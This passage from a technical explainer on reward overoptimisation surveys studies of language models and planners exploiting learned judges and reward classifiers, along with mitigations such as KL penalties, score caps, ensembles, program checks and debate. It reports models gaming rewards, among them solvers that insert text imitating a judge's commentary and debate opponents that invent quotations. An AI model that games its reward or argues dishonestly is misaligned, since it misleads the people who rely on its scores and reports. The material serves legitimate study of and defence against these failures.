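so it grows slowly, reaching 1.4 nats at $n=10$ and 3.6 at $n=100$. The gain in true reward followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a-b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

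The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. Broadly, $a$ describes how quickly true reward rises at first, and $b$ how strongly it later declines. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting level of zero at $d=a/b$. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$. The whole gain is therefore lost when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-$n$, and about seven times for reinforcement learning.

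Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then found that it still fitted up to $n=60{,}000$. It therefore predicted results beyond the data used to choose it, which is unusual for a fitted curve of this kind. The reinforcement-learning formula can't hold near the origin because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, had a smaller $b$ and so declined less. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance, regardless of size. Quadrupling the data improved the proxies, which repeating the same data four times didn't do. Many developers with a few thousand judge labels are not far above that 2,000 threshold, though a yes-or-no label carries different information from a comparison.

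The size of the model being trained made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position. The true reward of both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence that stronger planners don't exploit a reward any faster.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty didn't improve the true reward at any given distance from the original model. It only made the model stop moving away from the original sooner, much as ending training early would have done. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

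They suggest that errors on unfamiliar answers mostly explain the decline, though they didn't test this directly. Their experiment also leaves out mistakes by the judge, because the 6-billion-parameter model both supplied the labels and defined the truth. Everything that went wrong came from the proxy's failure to copy that model. A classifier trained on judge labels is also affected by the judge's own mistakes.

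### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also applies to methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The curve described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent it either, and may have made it worse.

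Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ labelled comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the expected gain in true reward satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among answers and $p$ is the share of answers in the data that are relevant to a given request. The $K$ in the formula reflects how far the model may move. The logarithm reflects how much the labels can reveal, because they can at best identify the top answer among those compared, and the best of $N$ normally distributed values is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above the average.

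If $p$ is 1%, then 10,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 5.3 nats and 100,000 support about 7.6. Ten times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only 20%. Moving further from the original model than the data support brings no extra benefit in theory and can make results worse in practice.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. The square-root-of-a-logarithm rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than a linear or square-root function of the amount of data. The proof assumes that each answer's true reward is independent of every other's. Real plans violate this assumption, since two plans that differ by one click usually succeed or fail together. The rule also levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves fall, so a developer can use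 it to estimate roughly when to stop, but not to predict what happens after that point.

### A rising score with no initial gain

All these curves start with an improvement, but some recent experiments on mathematics found none. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a language model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on the answers it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed near 20%.

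The earlier formula for a judge's acceptance rate, $a = qt + (1-q)f$, limits how far acceptance $a$ can exceed true success $q$:

$$a-q = (1-q)f - q(1-t) \le 1-q$$

Hard tasks leave the most room for exploitation because the gap can't exceed the percentage of wrong answers. With 20% of answers correct, the limit is 80 points, and Zhou measured a gap of 73.5. The experiment kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. With reasoning, accuracy on a related test was 84% and the gap was 8.6 points out of a possible 16.4.

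As a control, Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with a comparison to the correct answer and kept the rest of the training the same. Acceptance stayed roughly level and accuracy rose by 3 points, so the inflated acceptance came from rewarding the judge's verdict. Picking the best of several answers, with no training, also inflated acceptance in code and competition mathematics.

### Wang's experiment with frozen judges

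In Zhou's main experiment, one model was both planner and judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, separated the two roles by training small models with GRPO against fixed judges. This tested whether the speed and extent of exploitation depend on the judge itself or on how much more capable it is than the planner.

The planners were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judged whether a solution's final answer was right, given the problem but not the correct answer. The reward came from the judge's probabilities of Yes and No, rescaled to match how often the planners' answers were correct at the start. The reward therefore had the same form as a reward classifier's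 score, but the judges had not been trained on labels.

Each training step used eight answers to each of eight problems. Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that 80% of correct answers scored above it, then measured the share of wrong answers that also did. The table lists the twelve combinations by AUC before training. The later false-positive rates cover steps 101 to 150. The accuracies are for the held-out problems, with the planner always choosing its most probable next token.

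| Judge | Planner | AUC | False positives: before → after | Accuracy: before → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
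| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% → 99% | 61% → 47% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54% → 91% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |

False positives rose in every row. Accuracy stayed flat under the best judge and fell under most of the others, and no combination's average gain exceeded 4 points at any checkpoint. Under the weakest judges, the gap between the false-positive rate and 100% halved within about 20 steps, or roughly 1,300 answers.

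The accepted wrong answers looked like ordinary solutions. In one, Randy had drawn 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The planner got all three numbers right but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave the answer a score of 0.82. Among 220 such answers, 127 first went wrong in setting up the problem, 54 in the arithmetic and 28 in reading the question. In nearly every combination, they were shorter than the wrong answers that the judges rejected, so the planners weren't getting wrong answers accepted by making them longer. The judges already made these errors before training began, and training made them common.

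#### The control with gold reward

Flat accuracy could have meant that the training recipe doesn't work, so Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger planner then gained 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were the reason it had not improved before.

The smaller planner gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9, so its flat accuracy under the best judge is weak evidence about that judge. Its steep falls under weak judges are more informative, because it still solved 32% of the original 200 problems after 150 steps with gold reward, compared with 2% under OLMo-2-1B.

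The accuracy of answers sampled during training rose in eleven of the twelve combinations, but this was a misleading sign of learning. The planners sampled each word at random according to its probability, and training concentrated the samples on answers that were already most probable. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger planner's sampled accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 23 points, but the accuracy of its most probable answers had changed by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. The same concentration happened with gold reward. A developer who tracks only the success rate of training attempts could therefore mistake it for real improvement.

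#### AUC and the depth of exploitation

Wang measured the depth of exploitation as the share of the possible rise in the false-positive rate that occurred. If $f_0$ is the rate before training and $f$ the rate afterwards, the depth is $(f-f_0)/(1-f_0)$. The depth was 0.37 for Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller planner, and 0.99 for OLMo-2-1B.

Judges with a higher AUC before training were exploited less. The rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. This interval understates the uncertainty because the twelve combinations share judges and planners. Within each model family, the larger judge was also exploited less. Across families, AUC predicted individual cases poorly. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same AUC with the smaller planner, but their final false-positive rates were 86% and 76%.

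A comparison that Wang planned in advance is evidence against the idea that the capability gap is what matters for speed. The smaller planner with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a wider gap than the larger planner with the 7-billion-parameter one, yet it reached the halfway mark 3.5 times sooner. With only twelve combinations, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the gap from that of AUC.

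A critic's AUC doesn't reliably show whether it will help or harm a planner. Shum and colleagues' classifier for software agents had AUCs below 0.8 and still improved its planner, so an AUC that is dangerous on school maths may be good enough elsewhere. Wang also limits the finding to prompted judges, citing work by Huang and colleagues in which more accurate maths verifiers were still exploited, especially after fine-tuning. In the worked example above, an AUC of 0.97 didn't prevent collapse.

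The experiments used small models on one kind of task, with two to four runs per combination. They did not include a KL penalty, though one might have limited the damage, and the judges answered in one word without working through the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results. Nobody seems to have replicated them yet.

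Results from larger models offer some support. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model quickly learned to exploit the judge, and did so faster when the study weakened the judge further. The untuned judge in Yang and colleagues' web-agent study also gave high rewards to a planner that performed badly, so the problem isn't confined to mathematics.

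### When search alone exploits a model

A planner can exploit a learned model even when nobody trains the planner. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied robots and simulated agents that plan with a *latent world model*, a network that takes a sequence of actions and predicts numerical features of what the camera would show at the end. The planner searches for actions whose predicted features are closest to those of a picture of the goal, and this distance is the plan's *cost*.

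Their main tests used the cross-entropy method to search for plans. In each round, the method samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. Normally only the last plan would run, but Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in the simulator after every round.

On the Wall task, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the model's ratings of the plans kept improving. The search had found good plans and replaced them with bad ones that the model rated higher. Tian and colleagues call these plans *adversarial*, after images altered so that a classifier mislabels them.

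They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and search method, and counted the problems that some round of the search had solved but the final plan failed. In seven combinations, the search lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved. In the other six, it lost at most 8%, and in two of those it lost none. Exploitation by search is common but not certain, and it depends on whether the model has an error that the search can reach.

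On the Wall task, the error was traced to wrong labels. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the recorded images, but the stored positions changed by only one. The world model learned from both and underestimated by half how far each action moved the agent, so the search chose actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal because the held-out labels were wrong in the same way. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%, while the same fine-tuning on the original labels made little difference. This is the closest parallel to a judge with a systematic blind spot, because a classifier trained and tested on that judge's labels would also pass its tests.

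When a reward classifier scores a finished attempt, the actions really happened and only the verdict can be wrong. Here the outcome is a prediction, so the error can lie in the prediction as well as in the objective, since closeness to a picture isn't quite the same as success. Tian and colleagues separated these errors by computing the same cost from what the simulator actually showed. On Wall, this true cost rose after round 11, so the predicted world accounts for much of the failure. After 10 rounds, on average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. After 20 rounds only 44% did, so by then the search was selecting mostly on the model's mistakes.

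The world model's predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.51 on Wall. Checking whether the predicted end state looked unfamiliar did no better, because the search had chosen plans whose predicted end states looked like real images of success. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall to 52% but lowered it on two other tasks, where combinations of ordinary actions also led to wrong predictions.

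A small second network worked better. It estimates, from two consecutive predicted states, how much the agent must have moved between them. When Tian and colleagues penalised plans whose actions didn't match that estimate, success on Wall rose to 76% without correcting the labels. The check brought no significant gain on the six combinations that had lost few problems, and success on some of them was lower with it.

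A classifier that scores plans before anyone carries them out is also predicting how they will turn out. A search through many plans can therefore exploit the classifier's mistakes about the executor or the website, as well as its mistakes about what the customer wants.

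## Limits on the reward and the planner during training

A developer can reduce exploitation without changing the reward classifier by limiting how much training changes the planner or how much of a score counts. Most of these safeguards need no new labels, but they can hold back real improvement, and each tends to stop only one kind of error.

### The KL penalty and its strength

Developers usually apply the KL penalty token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard version, which adds the reward model's score at the end of the text and charges each token

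$$\beta\,\ln\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the planner now gives the token and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a reference version, usually the planner as it was before reinforcement learning. With $\beta = 0.02$, a token whose probability has risen from 10% to 40% costs $0.02 \ln 4 \approx 0.028$. Averaged over the planner's own output, the charges add up to $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

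The right $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) uses 0.01, while *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.1. But a correct answer earns 5 points in the 2024 study, so the penalty there is about as strong as a $\beta$ of 0.02 would be for a reward of 1.

Developers can instead choose a target for the KL divergence and let $\beta$ adjust. *ClaHF* (2026) uses such a controller, which it credits to Ziegler and colleagues (2019). A simple version is

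$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\left(1 + \eta\,\frac{D_{\text{KL}} - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

If the target is 4 nats, the measured divergence is 6 and $\eta$ is 0.1, $\beta$ rises by 5%.

The developer has to set the target using gold labels. In the invented jacket example, true success peaks at about 1.1 nats and has fallen to 55% by 1.7, so a target set slightly too high loses more than half the gain. The developer can save versions of the planner at several distances, have people check a sample of plans from each, and set the target where success is highest. Targets from other tasks are a poor guide because the divergence is summed over tokens, so longer plans accumulate more of it.

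*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the penalty's effect on a language model trained on a proxy reward. Without the penalty, the model ended with a true reward of 3.52 and a gap of 1.86 between proxy and true reward. With $\beta = 0.02$, the true reward was 3.78 and the gap 1.42. This improvement is consistent with Gao, Schulman and Hilton's earlier finding that the penalty works much like stopping training early. In a separate test, the share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 89.8% to 88.2%.

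*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a more basic objection, which is that maximising a flawed reward within a smaller region is still maximising a flawed reward. Whether this matters depends on how far away the exploits are. Suppose the reference planner scores $J_0$, a better planner scores $J_g$ at distance $D_g$, and an exploiting planner scores $J_h$ at a greater distance $D_h$. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ ranks the better planner first only if

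$$\frac{J_h - J_g}{D_h - D_g} < \lambda < \frac{J_g - J_0}{D_g}$$

Suppose the three scores are 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, and the better planner is at distance 4. If the exploiting planner is at distance 9, any $\lambda$ between 0.03 and 0.10 works. If it is at distance 5, no $\lambda$ works, because it would have to be both above 0.15 and below 0.10.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for a workable strength in four small grid games, using two kinds of policy and two measures of distance. In 9 of the 16 combinations of game, policy and distance, no workable strength existed for any of ten training runs. Their distances compare the situations and actions each policy produces, not token probabilities, but the same condition applies.

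The penalty also slows learning, and some recent models trained on rule-based rewards leave it out. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement that doesn't tie the planner to its starting point. The method subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the training objective. The gradient's length measures how sharply the average reward changes as training adjusts the planner's weights. Subtracting it steers training away from narrow peaks, where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot. Such peaks are often scoring errors, since changing the formatting rarely makes a wrong answer right.

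In one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs, a small planner learned school maths from a judge that could see the correct answers. The gradient grew just as the planner began to exploit the judge, and true reward collapsed. True reward didn't collapse when they added the new term. The method needs an extra gradient calculation at each update, and they don't claim that it prevents errors that cover a broad region. For example, if a classifier gives every wrong-size order a high score, there is no narrow peak for the planner to avoid.

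### Capping scores and rewarding differences

When a reward model scores every step, a planner can collect more reward by adding steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on maths problems, using a reward that combined a check of the final answer with the sum of the step scores. The language model learned to pad its solutions with steps of a single word or an emoji.

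They tried two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $r_k$ and sets anything above zero to zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\, 0)$$

Good steps then get zero reward and bad steps get a negative one, so padding can't raise the total. *Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's. The last step gets zero because the answer check already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. If four steps score 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. The total is 0.9, the first step's score, and adding more steps wouldn't change it.

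The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark, with the model always choosing its most probable next token.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Answer check only | 30.6% |
| Answer check + score for the whole solution | 30.6% |
| Answer check + step scores (after one pass through the data) | 11.2% |
| Answer check + step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Answer check + step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
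| Answer check + step scores with both | 31.4% |

The remedies clearly prevented the collapse. Here they improved on the answer check alone by less than a point, though the combination also helped on nearly all the other models and measures tested.

A cap can help even with a classifier that gives one score per plan, where there is no sum to inflate. In the jacket example, sound plans score 0.90 and convincing failures 0.95. If the developer treats every score above 0.90 as 0.90, the convincing failures lose their advantage, and true success levels off at 94% however weak the KL penalty is. The cap also removes the advantage of unfamiliar plans that score 1.00. In practice, sound plans have a range of scores, and those below the cap would still earn less reward than convincing failures. Lowering the cap would stop the planner from learning to prefer the better plans among those above it.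 In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, capping the reward reduced the gap between proxy and true reward from 1.86 to 1.48, a slightly smaller reduction than the KL penalty achieved.

### Several classifiers instead of one

A developer can also train several classifiers and use their average or lowest score. This reduces the effect of errors that only one classifier makes. If three classifiers give a wrong-size order 0.95, 0.15 and 0.10, the average is 0.40 and the minimum is 0.10. The minimum is safer against exploitation, but it also gives a sound plan a low score if any one classifier underrates it.

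The benefit disappears as errors become shared. If each of $m$ classifiers has errors with variance $v$, and the errors of any two have correlation $c$, the variance of the average's error is

$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{m}\right)$$

With $c = 0.6$, five classifiers cut the variance by only 32%, and adding more can't cut it by more than 40%. Optimisation makes this worse because it selects plans that all the classifiers overrate.

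Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that raising a language model's score from one reward model might not raise its score from another trained on the same data. Combining reward models reduced overoptimisation, and did so more when the models were pretrained separately with different random seeds than when they shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. Even separately pretrained models shared some errors, which the language model exploited.

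*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) had several models evaluate answers to school maths problems. The combined reward was smoother than the reward from one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward rose.

Disagreement between classifiers isn't a reliable warning either. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that disagreement among reward models fine-tuned from the same language model was only weakly related to their errors.

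Every extra classifier adds compute to training and scoring. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less compute, such as one network with several output layers, but the classifiers in these designs share most of their weights and so probably more of their errors. None of the designs helps with mistakes in the judge's labels, because every classifier would learn them. Labels from a second judge with access to the order log would help more than training with four new random seeds.

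### Requiring a program check first

A program may be able to verify part of a task even when no program can verify all of it. In the jacket example, a script could check the size and price on the confirmation page. The developer can then give zero reward to any plan that fails the check and use the classifier's score for plans that pass.

How much this helps depends on how many convincing failures the check catches. In the jacket example, convincing failures overtake sound plans when $\beta$ falls below about 0.018. If a check catches 90% of them, the remaining share is 0.2%, and the threshold becomes

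$$\frac{0.05}{\ln(0.30/0.002)} \approx 0.010$$

The planner can therefore train under a penalty roughly half as strong before the exploits take over, but they still take over eventually.

The score may add little if the check is complete. Gao, Xu and colleagues found that adding a whole-solution score to the answer check left accuracy unchanged. Their reward summed the two instead of counting the score only when the answer passed, so this is only indirect evidence about gating. Shum and colleagues did gain from adding a score to unit tests, perhaps partly because their reward still ranked failed attempts. A strict gate gives every failed attempt a reward of zero, so the planner learns nothing from a group in which all attempts fail the check. It also rejects good plans when the check is wrong, as OSWorld's scripts were for dozens of successful attempts.

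### ExecuCritic's weight for the critic

Cao and He let execution results decide how much a learned critic counts. A coding model writes eight programs for each problem, tests pass or fail each one, and the critic gives each a score. The program's advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i$$

where $A_i$ is the GRPO advantage from the tests, $S_i$ is the critic's score standardised in the same way, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The weight $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results in that group. It can range from −1 to 1.

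The table shows Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, between the critic's scores and the test results for two invented groups of four programs. In the first group, the critic agrees with the tests and $\rho$ is 0.89. In the second, it scores both failures above both successes and $\rho$ is −0.89.

| Program | Tests | Agreeing critic: score | Advantage | Conflicting critic: score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
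| 1 | pass | 0.9 | 1.58 | 0.2 | 1.58 |
| 2 | pass | 0.7 | 1.25 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| 3 | fail | 0.4 | −1.25 | 0.7 | −1.25 |
| 4 | fail | 0.2 | −1.58 | 0.9 | −1.58 |

The advantages are identical, because a negative weight reverses the critic's scores. In the second group, program 1 gets the most credit because the critic rated it lowest. Cao and He present the change of sign as protection against a bad critic, but if a critic is wrong about which programs pass, reversing its ranking of the passing programs doesn't make that ranking useful. Setting negative weights to zero would be safer. A critic with no correlation gets a weight of zero, so only the tests count.

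The formula also doesn't guarantee that a failed program gets a negative advantage. Suppose one of eight programs passes and scores 0.95, one fails but scores 0.90, and the other six fail and score about 0.1. The weight is 0.58, and the advantage of the failed program that scored 0.90 rises from −0.38 to about 0.10, so training makes that program more likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the correlation is undefined, and the paper gives no rule for this case.

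An 8-billion-parameter model trained with ExecuCritic solved an average of 48.3% of problems across six coding benchmarks, compared with 44.9% when trained on tests alone. On 300 real software issues, it solved 18.3%, compared with 14.6%, and the 95% interval for the gain was 1.9 to 5.5 points. Fixing the weight at 1 lowered the coding average to 46.0%, and removing the critic from the advantage lowered it to 45.2%. The weighting seems to matter, although nearly every change to the method lowered performance by about two points.

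The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.71 during training, as the critic learned from the same programs as the coder. The reported AUC of 0.73 doesn't fit a correlation of 0.71, because for pass-or-fail results and scores without ties, that AUC implies a correlation of at most 0.40. The two numbers probably come from different measurements.

Without execution results, a developer could calculate the weight from judge labels, but it would then measure agreement with the judge and would be high when the critic and the judge share a mistake. Running a judge on every attempt also removes the main reason to train a classifier. The remaining option is to have people check a sample of groups and use the average correlation as a fixed weight. That would catch a critic that is poor overall, but not one that fails on a particular kind of plan outside the sample.

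### A second player who argues against the plan

A weak judge may miss an error that it would recognise if someone pointed it out. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests this idea on competition-style maths problems. One model acts as both the solver, which writes a solution, and the opponent, which argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker, frozen judge reads both and votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the opponent's is 0.25. The correct answers are used only for measurement, not for judging or rewards.

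The study measures the judge's accuracy with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = (t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{a(1-a)}}$$

As in the earlier correction for judge errors, $t$ is the judge's recall, $f$ is its false-positive rate, $q$ is the share of answers that are correct, and $a$ is the share the judge accepts. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has one of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 63 correct and 6 wrong answers has an MCC of 0.69. If it later accepts 69 correct and 27 wrong answers, its MCC falls to 0.20, although it is still right 72% of the time.

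Without an opponent, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver learned to insert text that imitated the judge's commentary, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. With an opponent, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with an opponent, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on correct answers. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without gold labels can't tell when to stop training.

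When the study kept the judge from reasoning at length, the opponent alone helped less, and letting the solver reply made up much of the difference. But opponents facing this weaker judge sometimes argued dishonestly, inventing quotations and accusing the solver of misreading the problem.

The opponent can exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the study imposed limits of 50 to 150 words. Training against a frozen opponent worked no better than training without one. Debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in exploitation. The reported 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak is too high, because the statistical comparison pools four debate runs with different settings and treats answers to the same question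 as independent.

For a planner, the opponent could read the action log and point out that the cart held a size L. A reward classifier is trained only on action records, without such arguments, so this method needs a judge that can read them. That brings back the cost of calling a judge for every attempt.

### Rejecting experience that lowers the expected return

Opryshko and colleagues filter what the planner learns from. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning, applies to algorithms that store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Each item of experience records a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. When the reward differs enough from what the agent's own reward model predicted, the method does the following:

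1. It makes two temporary copies of the agent and trains one with the new item and one without it.
2. It runs both resulting policies and estimates their returns with the agent's current reward model and value function.
3. It keeps the item only if including it doesn't lower the estimate.

In one game, an agent is meant to push a box up, but a faulty tile gives it 5 points each time it steps there. An ordinary agent learns to return to the tile, moving the box down in the process. The filtered agent predicts that learning from the bonus would make it push the box up less often. Pushing the box up has a high value under its current estimate, so it discards the experience.

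If the estimate is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the method rejects any item that would lower true return by more than $2\epsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\epsilon$. In four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, it performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the errors. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks.

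The guarantee depends on a good estimate, which the agent has to learn from experience free of exploits. Without such clean data to start from, the method did no better than ordinary training. In the box game, 300 training steps on clean data were enough. Opryshko and colleagues got clean data by removing the faulty feature from the grid games and by using random actions in the robot tasks, which were unlikely to produce an exploit by chance. Even without the filter, an agent that kept the reward model learned from clean data matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks.

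For a planner trained on judge labels, the clean data would have to be attempts that people had checked for convincing failures. If wrong-size orders with high scores remain in the starting data, the estimate already assigns them a high value, and the filter lets more of them through. Nobody has shown that the method works for language-model planners, and training two temporary copies of a large model for each suspicious attempt would take a lot of compute.

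## Ordering the stages of training

The timing of each training stage has to be chosen separately from the limits on the reward and the planner. A classifier trained too early learns from mistakes the planner will soon stop making, and one left unchanged for too long has to score plans unlike any in its training data. The schedule below gives a workable order for the stages. No study has tested all of it, but studies of web agents and reasoning models have tested several parts.

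### A full schedule

```
 1  SET UP      freeze the executor; set aside tasks for tests and audits
 2  WARM START  train the planner on a few hundred checked demonstrations
 3  PLANS       run the current planner several times on each training task
 4  LABELS      have the judge label the attempts; have people check a sample
                if the judge keeps making the same mistake:
                    fix its prompt or evidence and repeat 4
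 5  CLASSIFIER  train on all labels so far; test on tasks kept out of training
                if it fails a test: go to 3 for more attempts
 6  FREEZE      fix the classifier; save the planner as the reference
 7  PLANNER     train the planner on the frozen classifier's scores
                until its drift from the reference reaches the limit
 8  AUDIT       have people or programs check fresh plans
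 9  DECIDE      if true success rose and false positives did not:
                    save the planner, extend the drift limit, go to 7
                else if no refresh has happened yet, or the last one helped:
                    REFRESH: keep the new plans for labelling,
                    restore the best saved planner, go to 3
                else: STOP and return the best saved planner
```

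The table gives the condition for moving on at each boundary and the cost of bad timing.

| Boundary | Move on when | If too early | If too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start → plans | many tasks have both successes and failures | nearly every attempt fails | the planner copies its demonstrations and explores less |
| Plans → labels | the attempts cover many tasks and come from the warm-started planner | a few tasks dominate the labels | the developer pays for near-duplicates |
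| Labels → classifier | the human check finds few accepted failures and no recurring cause | the classifier learns the judge's blind spot | extra labels add little |
| Classifier → planner training | the classifier passes its tests on the current planner's attempts | the planner learns from the classifier's errors | little harm except delay, since the planner isn't changing |
| Planner training → audit | drift reaches the limit | people spend hours confirming that little has changed | exploits have spread |
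| Audit → refresh | false positives rise or true success stalls | the new plans resemble the old ones | few true successes are left to label |
| Audit → stop | a refresh brings no further gain | the developer gives up further improvement | true success falls |

The first boundary matters partly because of how GRPO works. With yes-or-no rewards, a group of $G$ attempts is useful only if it contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of that is

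$$1-q^G-(1-q)^G$$

A group of five attempts has a 23% chance of containing both successes and failures when the planner's success rate $q$ is 5%, and an 83% chance when $q$ is 30%. Graded scores help when all the attempts in a group have the same outcome, but the classifier still needs real successes to train on. The judge from the earlier example accepts 90% of successes and 15% of failures, so about three quarters of its "success" labels would be wrong when $q$ is 5%, compared with 28% when $q$ is 30%. It therefore makes sense to improve a weak planner by imitation before paying for labels.

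The attempts also have to be independent. *WEBSERV* (2025) points out that when several agents use the same copy of a website, they can interfere with each other and make training unstable. If one agent empties another's cart, the judge will correctly record a failure that the plan didn't cause.

### How much imitation should come first

Yang and colleagues warm-started their web agent on demonstrations from a 235-billion-parameter model, which made four attempts at each task. GPT-4.1 judged the attempts, and the researchers kept the shortest successful one for each task, with a limit on the number of tasks per website. This gave 412 demonstrations on 70 websites. Training a 4-billion-parameter planner on them for three passes raised its average success rate from 39.3% to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 68.4%.

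They also ran reinforcement learning without a warm start. The training reward ended at a similar level, but success on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark stayed about 10 points lower throughout, a gap that a developer watching only the reward would have missed. The biggest difference was on hard tasks, where reinforcement learning added 22.3 points after a warm start and only 2.3 without one. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) also found the warm start important when they compared starting points for a web agent in *WebAgent-R1*.

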